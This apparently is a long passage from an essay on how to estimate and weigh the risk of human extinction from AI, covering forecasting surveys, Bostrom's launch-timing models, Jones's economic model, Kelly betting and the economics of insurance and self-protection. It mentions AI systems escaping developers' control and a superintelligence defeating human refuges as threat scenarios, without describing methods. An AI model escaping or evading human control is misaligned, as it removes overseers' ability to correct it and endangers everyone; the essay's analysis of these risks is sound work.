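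A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting similar past events. Car insurers do this with drivers from the same city, and their estimates might vary by 20 percent depending on the data they choose. The group of past events is called a reference class, and there is no good one for extinction from AI. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass casualties. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence about whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

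A forecaster can also reason from a theory. Asteroids are arguably the one existential risk for which this works. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often very large impacts should occur, even though nobody has seen one. AI risk depends on technological progress and political decisions, which follow no comparable law.

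That leaves personal judgement, and the best evidence about how well it works comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting political and economic events) spent months estimating risks and trying to persuade each other. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the tournament's graph. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the cutoffs for these two groups differ by a factor of at least 100. The organizers reported that few people changed their minds.

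| Group | Outcome | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 5% | Not given |
| Same survey, through loss of control | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 10% | Not given |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 10% | 18.3% |
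| Tournament, AI experts | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | Not given |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | Not given |

Part of the gap between the surveys and the tournament comes from differences in their questions, since the tournament's question set a deadline and did not count disempowerment. This difference can't explain the gap between the two groups within the tournament, who answered the same question.

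Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of accuracy about rare disasters, though they think that superforecasters deserve more weight than AI experts if anyone does. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1 percent, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1 percent chance. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing F score better than G, one would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

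Those figures are so large partly because only about one event in a hundred in the example is rare enough to tell F and G apart. A test of only rare events would work much faster. If G gave 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated one-in-a-million events, almost certainly none would happen, and the chance of that would be only about 5 percent if G were right. So we can catch a forecaster who overestimates rare events if there are hundreds of such events and they resolve soon. The reference class problem is harder, because a forecaster who did well on 300 questions about floods and bank failures would still have no record on superintelligence.

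Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that already worry about extinction. One popular scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to report a figure toward the top of their range. These are reasons to expect a bias, but they don't measure it. The essay also mentions reasons to expect underestimates, but sets them aside because it places the burden of proof on people who want restrictions.

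### Hickman's defense of forecasting

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. When Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", they leave readers to guess what that word means, and people interpret such words very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor have a fair answer, which is that people also interpret numbers differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent.

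Hickman also argues that people can usefully put a number on an event that lacks a clear reference class. The escalation of a war to nuclear weapons has hardly any precedents, yet governments have to think about it. Her main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine, where a changing forecast gave readers information that conflicting articles did not. In December 2021, while commentators disagreed about whether Russia would invade, forecasters on Metaculus put the probability at 34 percent. The figure was 45 percent in late January and 70 percent by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

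This is good evidence that groups can forecast political events a few weeks ahead. It does not refute the argument about rare disasters, because the invasion was never a remote possibility and everyone soon found out who was right. For AI, Hickman suggests tracking people's records on nearer questions, such as how fast the technology improves, and trusting those who are consistently less surprised by events. That would show who understands AI progress, but the same people may not understand the danger.

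Hickman makes a stronger point about using numbers in an argument. In her example, someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. The same person gives a 1 percent chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and says such an attack would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, though Hickman doesn't mention it. A 1 percent chance of an event that would leave a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the person's total estimate. Nobody could have found this mistake if the person had only called extinction "very unlikely".

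### Newer estimates and what they are conditional on

Individual experts' estimates from 2026 are mostly higher than the tournament's. In the essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton says, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", then calls 10 percent within a decade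 "not an unreasonable estimate".

People who speak publicly about extinction are not a random sample, so these figures don't measure what researchers think on average. Selection can affect such estimates greatly. For example, the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent before the event began.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) set a lower bar for disaster and also arrived at figures around 10 percent. It questioned 272 experts in three rounds. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if things continue as they are. The study counted a loss of $100 billion or a million deaths as catastrophic, and both fall far short of extinction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many frameworks for managing risk treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe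 over five years as intolerable.

Some of the agreement on ten percent may be repetition, since it is a round number that people have now heard many times. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, and their median answer was 10 percent. Kauk does not treat the answers as independent judgements, because the models probably repeat their training data, including reports of the expert surveys. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that people will similarly use published medians as the starting point for later forecasts.

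Williams's estimate includes a condition that the survey questions lack. Engineers who give a plane a 10 percent chance of crashing mean if it takes off. A researcher who gives AI a 10 percent chance of causing extinction is averaging over all possible futures, including those in which governments step in. A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explains the difference with an asteroid. If astronomers were sure they could deflect it, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but canceling the deflection mission for that reason would be a mistake.

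The surveys therefore give neither of the two probabilities that the cost-loss rule compares. If respondents expect strong regulation, their 10 percent understates the danger without it. The same commenter doubts that anyone could define a future without precautions, because companies make their systems controllable as part of making them useful.

### What a poorly grounded number should do to concern

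Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about methods does not show that the risk is small, because it counts equally against a confident estimate of one in a million. Another reader raised this point beneath the essay, asking whether uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about bias does support a lower figure, but it doesn't show how much lower.

Greater uncertainty about a risk can raise its average estimate, which is the figure that matters for a decision. Suppose someone starts with a risk of 1 percent, then admits that it could equally be 0.1, 1 or 10 percent. The middle value is still 1 percent, but the average is now 3.7 percent, because 10 is much further above 1 than 0.1 is below it. It is also hard to get the figure very low by distrusting the experts. Suppose a reader is 90 percent sure that the surveys are worthless, and would put the risk at 0.1 percent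 without them. If the reader gives the researchers' estimate of 10 percent a 10 percent chance of being right, the average is still about 1.1 percent.

This reasoning can make any alarming claim count as a serious risk. Narayanan and Kapoor open with an imaginary forecast that aliens have an 80 percent chance of landing within ten years. A reader who gave that forecast even a 1 percent chance of being correct would have to take a 0.8 percent risk of aliens seriously. The sensible response is to give a bare assertion almost no weight. Applied to AI, the calculation therefore assumes what it is meant to show unless there is independent reason to think the researchers know something, such as an argument about how AI systems come to pursue the wrong goals or evidence of systems evading control.

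In the plane analogy, ignorance favors caution. If the engineers said that the design was new, that they had no record of similar planes, and that they could not calculate how safe it was, no passenger would take that as a reason to board. No regulator would certify the plane either, because a manufacturer has to show that an aircraft is safe before it may carry anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to the 10 percent would therefore be reasons to ground the plane.

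Critics of the airplane analogy place the burden of proof on those who would restrict AI, for a political reason. A passenger who refuses to board gives up only their own trip, while a government that restricts AI takes something from people who may reasonably reject the forecast. Defenders of the analogy can answer that developers also impose a risk on people who have not agreed to it. Better estimates would narrow this disagreement but not settle it, because the two sides disagree about who owes whom a justification.

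### The passenger's choice at 10, 1 and 0.1 percent

For an ordinary trip, the decision not to board the plane hardly depends on which estimate is used. A 1 percent chance of crashing would make the flight about 100,000 times as dangerous as a normal one, and a 0.1 percent chance about 10,000 times. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, so if each had a 0.1 percent chance of crashing, there would be about a hundred crashes daily. Nobody would fly to a conference at that risk, so a passenger would refuse to board at the superforecasters' 0.38 percent just as they would at the survey's 10 percent.

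The exact probability starts to matter when the trip is worth more. Economists price such risks using the value of a statistical life, the amount a society will spend on small risk reductions per death avoided. If we assume a round $10 million, the risk on a normal flight costs a passenger about $1. A risk of 0.1 percent costs $10,000, 1 percent costs $100,000 and 10 percent costs $1 million, though people would probably demand more than this to accept such a large chance of death. A holiday is rarely worth $10,000 more than its fare, but a passenger flying to a transplant that will save their life should readily accept a 0.1 percent risk and might well accept 10 percent.

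A commenter on Hanania's article argues that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction call for much the same policy, which is to reduce the risk by a few orders of magnitude. That is right for precautions that cost little compared with the loss, but the size of the risk matters for expensive ones. A measure that halves the risk removes 5 percentage points if the risk is 10 percent and 0.05 points if it is 0.1 percent, so the most worth spending on it falls by a factor of 100.

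## What is given up by not boarding the plane

Refusing to board is an easy decision when it means only missing a trip. But suppose the plane is the last flight out of a besieged city where one in four of the people who stay will die. The engineers still give the plane a 10 percent chance of crashing, but most people would board because doing so cuts their risk of death from 25 percent to 10 percent.

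Boarding breaks even when the plane's risk of death equals the risk of staying on the ground, which is close to zero at home and 25 percent in the city. Another way out of the city can change the answer. If a road convoy leaves the next morning with a 5 percent risk of death, and a night in the city adds 1 percent, waiting for the convoy carries a risk of about 6 percent, and the passenger should not board the plane.

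Harari and his co-authors do not describe the ground where humanity would stay if it did not board. Most readers will picture an ordinary airport, and some of the sharpest disagreement about the analogy is over whether they should picture one.

### Russian roulette or heart surgery

Some writers prefer to compare the choice to Russian roulette, where refusing to play means giving up nothing. A player loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder and fires at their own head. They have a one-in-six chance of dying and gain nothing worth having if they live. Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy used the comparison in the title of a 2023 article in the magazine Nautilus, "Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette". In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom cites that article and remarks Russell made in Geneva in April 2024 as examples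 of an analogy he thinks is misplaced.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to bring the danger to public attention, and he still takes it seriously. But he objects that the roulette player is healthy. He compares humanity instead to a patient with advanced heart disease who can expect to live several more months, and whose daily risk of death is small but rising. Bypass surgery might kill the patient on the operating table, but if it works, the patient gains many more years in better health.

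The disease in this analogy stands for ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom hopes that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

A heart patient can ask how often the surgeon has done the operation and how many patients survived. The patient can also refuse, whereas nobody has asked humanity for its consent. Bostrom's point about the alternative holds despite these differences, because a patient who doubts the surgeon is still ill.

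### Bostrom's go/no-go model

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch goes well, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that rate people would live for another 1 / 0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies at once. With x for the probability of that, launching raises life expectancy if

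(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

The limit depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence raised their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent, and if it added nothing, the limit would be zero. At the plane's 10 percent risk, a launch breaks even if it raises life expectancy to 40 / 0.9, or about 44.4 years, so four and a half extra years would be enough to justify it.

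Bostrom also gives a general formula that allows for better lives as well as longer ones. Launching is worthwhile if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are weights for the quality of life before and after. Someone with a constant yearly risk m lives for 1/m years on average, so the formula compares quality times length in the two cases. If life became twice as good but no longer, the limit would be 50 percent.

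Living for 1,400 years is so large a benefit that a small chance of it can outweigh a much larger risk of extinction. Suppose that a launch carries a 10 percent risk of extinction and that survivors will probably gain no extra years. The launch still raises life expectancy if survivors have a 1-in-300 chance of living for 1,400 years. Anyone who thinks that AI researchers cannot estimate the probability of extinction should be equally wary of estimates of this benefit, since a superintelligence curing aging would also be unprecedented.

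### How long to wait

A patient can also put off surgery in the hope of a safer method, but may die while waiting. Bostrom's next model adds this option. The probability of disaster starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction each year as safety research advances, while ordinary causes kill people at a rate of 2.5 percent a year.

Waiting a year is better if research raises the chance of success by a larger percentage than the share of people who die before the launch. Suppose the risk of disaster is 50 percent, and research cuts it by a twentieth each year. After a year the risk is 47.5 percent, so the chance of success has risen from 50 to 52.5 percent. This is a relative improvement of 5 percent, which is more than the 2.5 percent of people who die in the meantime. If the risk is only 10 percent, the same rate of research raises the chance of success from 90 to 90.5 percent, a relative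 improvement of about 0.6 percent, which is less than the share of people who die.

Bostrom finds the best launch date by setting the derivative of life expectancy to zero, which gives a delay of

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, which equals −ln(1 − g) if the risk falls by a fraction g each year. When the expression in brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. Otherwise, it is best to wait until the risk has dropped to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). The table shows this threshold and the resulting delays for several rates of progress.

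| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Delay from 10% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 26 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 20 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 9.4 years | 15 years |
| 20% | 9.8% | 5 weeks | 7.3 years | 9.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.7 years |

If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best delay is 8.8 years, which raises average life expectancy from 700 years to about 774. The launch would still carry a 32 percent chance of killing everyone, and a fifth of the people alive at the start would already have died. The best delay is longest when the initial risk is high and research reduces it fairly slowly, because a long wait is unnecessary if research is very fast and nearly useless if it is very slow. If the risk is extremely high and never falls, the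 best policy is never to launch.

The best launch date also depends on other assumptions. In the same example, someone who discounts the future by 3 percent a year cares less about living for centuries and would wait about 15 years instead of 8.8. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the wait drops to about 6 years. Bostrom also allows for people who value each additional year less than the last, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. For these people, the best launch date is later.

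In a more detailed version, Bostrom supposes that safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before releasing it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. The best launch date then depends on the results, so a sensible developer launches early after a run of passes and keeps working after failures. In the surgery analogy, the patient hurries to the hospital and then lets the doctors run tests before they operate.

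One simplification makes these models favor launching too early. Bostrom derives his yearly death rate of 2.5 percent from an average of 40 years left to live. But most of those deaths are decades away, and the actual rate, 170,000 deaths a day, is only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. A short delay would therefore mean fewer deaths than the model implies. With the actual death rate and a risk that falls by 5 percent a year, the threshold for launching drops from 32 percent to about 12 percent. The threshold would rise as the people now alive aged, but someone starting from a 50 percent risk should still wait much longer than 8.8 years.

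Death rates also differ from person to person. If superintelligence added 20 years to everyone's life, launching it would raise the life expectancy of someone with 10 years left at any risk below 67 percent, but of someone with 60 years left only at a risk below 25 percent. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young, comfortable people. He argues that a society that gives priority to the worst off should therefore launch sooner than his other models suggest. He also acknowledges that many old people would rather protect their grandchildren than improve their own odds.

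Superintelligence is also not the only possible treatment for aging. If ordinary medicine could slow aging, people would lose less by waiting. In Bostrom's example, age-related decline falls by 90 percent within five years. It might then make sense to delay superintelligence for 50 years, because that wait would add no more risk of death than a delay of less than 10 years does now. He treats this as a variation on his main model and does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although that likelihood affects how ill the patient in the analogy is.

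He does not present any of this as a policy recommendation. Nobody controls the launch date, and trying to delay it could backfire, for example by pushing development into military programs or less cooperative countries. A temporary pause could also become permanent. These dangers count against a badly designed pause, but they also give reason to doubt that "swift to harbor" is safe, because that plan works only if developers actually stop once they get there.

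### Whose lives the calculation counts

Bostrom bases his models on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. He applies it to people alive today. In extinction, each of them would lose the rest of their life, and the loss of all later generations would add nothing to the harm. Critics have objected that hardly anyone thinks this way about the end of humanity. Bostrom has replied that he would not defend the view as correct or as his considered position. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible ethics, and that it is worth working out what each part implies.

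The best time to launch depends heavily on which view one takes. If the aim is to maximize the chance that humanity survives, as in a 2021 model by Damon Binder that Bostrom cites, waiting is dangerous only because something else might cause extinction first. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year, and research cuts the risk from AI by 10 percent a year, the best policy is to wait until the risk from AI falls to about 0.9 percent. Under Bostrom's assumptions, the threshold is 19 percent. With a starting risk of 10 percent, the best policy is therefore to launch at once under Bostrom's assumptions, but to wait about 22 years if only humanity's survival matters.

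Even a little concern for future people makes a longer wait acceptable. One reader of the paper suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the example where the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, they could then wait about 22 years instead of 8.8, which would cut the risk at launch from 32 percent to 16 percent.

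Another reader drew a more disturbing consequence from one of Bostrom's footnotes, where the probability of doom can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the remaining 3 percent lives of 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42 (0.03 × 1,400). This would be an improvement by the standard of the go/no-go model, but almost everyone would regard it as an atrocity. The reader added that a 97 percent chance of killing everybody is even worse, because it would probably leave nobody to carry on.

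Bostrom replied that the go/no-go model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He also thinks killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance. Even if a lottery gave everyone the same chance, the outcomes would be extremely unequal, with most people dead and a few living for centuries.

Inequality is a real reason to object to the lottery more than to the gamble. The other distinction is less convincing when the risk is known to be high, because a developer who launches a system with a 32 percent chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing something to happen. Bostrom's first reply is right about what the model shows, but it also limits how much the surgery analogy can support. A rise in average life expectancy is a good reason for one patient to have an operation, but a much weaker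 reason to impose a gamble on eight billion people.

### How much risk wealth can justify

Nearly all of the benefit in Bostrom's models comes from longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones also considers what risk would be worth taking if AI only made people richer. The working paper, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, is unrelated to Harris and Raskin's talk of the same main title.

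In Jones's simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. He calls his risk figures "completely made up". He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what the average American consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of losing that is equivalent to losing 6 percent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so people should use the AI. As they get richer, however, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume, and they should stop when it is worth ten times their annual consumption. If the risk were 2 percent a year, the equivalent loss would be 12 percent from the beginning, and they should never start.

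How soon people should stop using the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as they get richer. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1, the utility function, which assigns a value to each level of consumption, is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value. People would then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists often assume a higher coefficient. With a coefficient of 2, people would stop after four and a half years, when they were 57 percent richer, and would accept a total risk of 4 percent.

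The difference arises because the value of consumption has a ceiling when the coefficient is above 1. If death is worth 0 and an average American life today is worth 6, then with a coefficient of 2 even infinite wealth is worth only 7. A person living that average life could therefore lose 6 but gain at most 1.

In a second model, society faces a single risk when it adopts AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting for each of several possible benefits, including an economic "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

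| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10%, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

The 7.1 percent for infinite consumption is half the risk that would be acceptable if the economy did not grow without AI. In that case, moving from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14 percent. The acceptable risk is lower because Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, which would bring people closer to the ceiling anyway.

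Halving the death rate has a much larger effect. In the model, it falls from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones explains that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both concern the chance of being alive, and that extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does. With risk aversion of 2 or 3, no amount of money would justify boarding the plane at a 10 percent risk, but a doubled lifespan would. People who disagree about AI may therefore be picturing different benefits, and someone who expects only faster economic growth has little reason to accept Bostrom's comparison with surgery.

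Jones also shows that concern for future generations does not always favor caution. If AI only makes people richer, putting more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk toward zero. If AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent, because everyone born later would benefit too. In Jones's simplest example, a fixed number of people are born each year. If AI doubled their lifespans, the population would eventually double, and someone who wanted to maximize total well-being would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction in exchange.

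That conclusion holds only if the choice is between AI now and AI never. If a later launch could bring the same long lives at a lower risk, future generations would benefit from the delay. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling and apply his calculations then. Tom Houlden's extension of the model adds the option to pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and in the corrected version pausing is the best choice in some cases where it wasn't in the original.

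Jones's calculations, like Bostrom's, treat a certainty that 10 percent of people will die as equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everyone will. He notes that many people do not see the two as equally bad, and that taking their view would lower the acceptable risk.

### Staking everything on one good bet

In early 2023, while working on AI safety at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he might accept up to a 2 percent probability of existential catastrophe in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He called this his "Faust parameter". Someone whose limit is 2 percent values those answers at about 2 percent of everything the catastrophe would destroy. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Aaronson wrote that "curiosity and wonder" were central to his reason for wanting language models to continue.

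Some readers mistook Aaronson's 2 percent, the highest risk he would accept, for his estimate of the danger. When pressed for an estimate in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he also put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at around 2 percent. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favored going ahead "with extreme caution". In a later review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he was still less sure of disaster than they were, but agreed that governments need to be more careful.

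Aaronson also offered an analogy for the harm that refusing to board can do. Activists in the 1970s and 1980s were certain that they were protecting the world from nuclear power, and they assumed that going without it was safe. He argued that by making nuclear plants slow and expensive to build, they increased the world's reliance on fossil fuels and so contributed to climate change.

The blogger Scott Alexander agrees with him about nuclear power, and thinks that excessive caution has done similar harm in medical research and housing. But he argued that AI calls for a different rule, which he took from gambling. Suppose you have $1,000 and can bet any part of it, double or nothing, on a coin flip that you guess correctly 75 percent of the time. Every dollar you bet returns $1.50 on average. If you bet everything on five flips in a row, you will have about $7,600 on average, but you have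 a 24 percent chance of ending up with $32,000 and a 76 percent chance of ending up with nothing.

The Kelly criterion is a formula for the share of one's money to bet so that it grows fastest in the long run, which in this game is one half. Someone who bets half each time and wins three flips out of four turns $1,000 into about $1,690, whereas someone who bets everything loses it all on the one losing flip. Alexander concluded that a civilization should bet boldly on technology but never stake everything at once. Ten gambles on technologies like nuclear power, each with even odds of going badly, would bring some accidents and a great deal of progress. If going badly meant destroying the world, the chance that anyone survived all ten would be 1 in 1,024.

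Taken strictly, the Kelly criterion would forbid any risk of losing everything, however small. Alexander did not go that far. He pointed out that even the first vaccination carried some tiny chance of killing everyone, and he agreed that never building AI would be depressing. His argument is a reason to treat extinction differently from ordinary failure, but it does not establish whether a risk of 2 percent or 0.02 percent is acceptable.

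The Kelly criterion and Jones's one-in-three gamble both come from a logarithmic utility function but value ruin differently. Under the Kelly criterion, having no money is infinitely bad, so no prize can compensate for it. Jones gives death a value of zero, which makes it a finite loss that a large enough gain can outweigh. The mathematics cannot determine which valuation is right for human extinction.

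Betting half also makes sense only if the gambler can keep the other half. A gambler whose money will be confiscated at midnight has little reason to hold any back. Bostrom's patients are in roughly that position, because each will die within decades whatever happens to AI. Humanity as a whole has no such deadline and can keep most of what it has while it waits for better odds.

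## Paying for precaution as a kind of insurance

Homeowners buy insurance because they cannot limit their exposure to fire the way a gambler limits losses by betting only part of their money. Russell spoke of insuring against an AI catastrophe without saying what the premium or payout would be, and both are harder to identify than they might seem.

### How insurers price a risk

Suppose that 10,000 homeowners each have a 1 percent chance of a fire that would do $300,000 of damage. About 100 of them will have a fire, for a total of about $30 million in damage. No owner knows whose house will burn, but an insurer can be nearly certain that there will be between 70 and 130 fires. If every owner pays $3,000, the payments cover the losses on average. The insurer also has to pay its staff, keep a reserve for bad years and make a profit, so it might charge $3,600.

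At that price the owners lose $600 each on average. They still have good reason to buy, because a dollar matters more to someone who has just lost a house than to someone who hasn't. Economists call people risk-averse if they prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same average. An owner with logarithmic utility and $400,000 in total wealth, including the house, would pay up to about $5,500 to eliminate the risk.

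The arrangement depends on the fires being mostly unrelated. If one wildfire burned all 10,000 houses, the insurer would owe $3 billion but would have collected only $36 million. Insurers protect themselves by selling policies in many regions and buying cover from other insurers. Neither measure would help with extinction, which would affect every policyholder at once and leave nobody to pay claims or receive the money. Ordinary insurance can still cover smaller harms from AI, such as fraud or a crash by a self-driving car.

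### Reducing a loss or making it less likely

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished three ways of dealing with a possible loss. With market insurance, people pay someone else to compensate them. With self-insurance, they spend money to make the loss smaller if it happens. With self-protection, they spend money to make it less likely. *Prevention and precaution*, Courbage, Rey and Treich's survey of the research that followed, gives seat belts as an example of self-insurance and stronger locks as an example of self-protection. Good brakes do both, since they prevent some accidents and make others less severe.

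Whether a precaution is self-insurance or self-protection can depend on which event one counts as the loss. A sprinkler is self-insurance against fire because it makes fires less damaging, but it is self-protection against losing the house because it makes that loss less likely. Similarly, a way of shutting down an AI system that has escaped its developers' control would reduce both the harm from an escape and the probability of extinction.

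If the loss is extinction, nearly all precaution is self-protection. A stocked refuge from which a few thousand survivors could rebuild would count as self-insurance, but it might not be much use against a superintelligence that could find it. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) extends Ehrlich and Becker's distinctions to whole countries. A country struck by an earthquake can hope for help from abroad, which humanity as a whole cannot.

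Market insurance can also affect how much self-protection people buy. A homeowner with full coverage has less reason to fit better locks, unless the insurer charges less for houses that have them. Ehrlich and Becker showed that insurance can either discourage or encourage self-protection. No insurer can offer AI developers a discount on extinction coverage, so any reward for making extinction less likely has to come from somewhere else.

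### Why a cautious person may refuse to pay

Greater risk aversion is a reason to spend more on insurance, but not always a reason to spend more on preventing an AI disaster. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (Dionne and Eeckhoudt, 1984 working paper, published as an article in 1985) showed that greater risk aversion always raises spending on self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, in a simple model with one possible loss. It does not always raise spending on self-protection, which reduces the probability of the loss.

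Suppose someone has wealth of 10 and a 50 percent chance of losing 8. A payment of 1.5 would cut the chance to 30 percent. Without the payment, the expected loss is 0.5 × 8 = 4. With it, the expected cost is 1.5 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.9, so a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average, pays. A person with logarithmic utility compares

0.5 × ln 10 + 0.5 × ln 2 = 1.50

with

0.7 × ln 8.5 + 0.3 × ln 0.5 = 1.29

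and refuses. The table compares this offer with two others. One is a self-insurance measure that also costs 1.5 and leaves the probability at 50 percent, but cuts the loss from 8 to 4.8. The other is a full insurance policy for 4.5, which is more than the expected loss.

| Choice | Chance of loss | Left if no loss | Left after a loss | Average left | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50% | 10 | 2 | 6.0 | 1.50 |
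| Self-protection for 1.5 | 30% | 8.5 | 0.5 | 6.1 | 1.29 |
| Self-insurance for 1.5 | 50% | 8.5 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 1.72 |
| Market insurance for 4.5 | 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.70 |

The risk-averse person accepts the overpriced insurance policy and refuses the self-protection, although self-protection leaves them with more on average. Both forms of insurance improve the worst outcome, but self-protection makes it worse, because someone who pays for it and still suffers the loss has 0.5 left instead of 2. Unreliable self-insurance can also make the worst outcome worse, since a household whose sprinkler fails in a fire loses both the house and the price of the sprinkler.

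Whether risk aversion leads people to spend more on making a loss less likely, which economists call self-protection, depends on how likely the loss was to begin with. Cutting a risk from 90 percent to 70 percent makes a bad outcome less likely, but it also makes the outcome harder to predict, which a risk-averse person may dislike. Cutting a risk from 10 percent to 5 percent makes a bad outcome less likely and the outcome easier to predict. Dionne and Eeckhoudt found that for quadratic utility functions, a common type, risk aversion raises self-protection when the initial probability is below one half and lowers it when the probability is above one half. Courbage and colleagues report that for other functions the threshold depends on the person's preferences.

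To cut the chance of losing 8 from 10 percent to 5 percent, the person in the example would pay up to 0.4 if they were risk-neutral and up to about 0.63 if they had logarithmic utility. Risk aversion therefore probably favors spending more on precaution at the probabilities that most AI researchers give.

The timing of the payment also matters. In the example, the payment and the possible loss come out of the same wealth at the same time, whereas people would pay for AI precaution years before a disaster. Economists call people prudent if they save more when their future income becomes less certain. When the payment and loss coincide and the probability of loss is about one half, a prudent person spends less on self-protection than a risk-neutral one, because the money would be useful after a loss. But Mario Menegatti showed in 2009 that a prudent person spends more if the payment comes earlier,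 in a period with no risk.

### Why death changes the calculation

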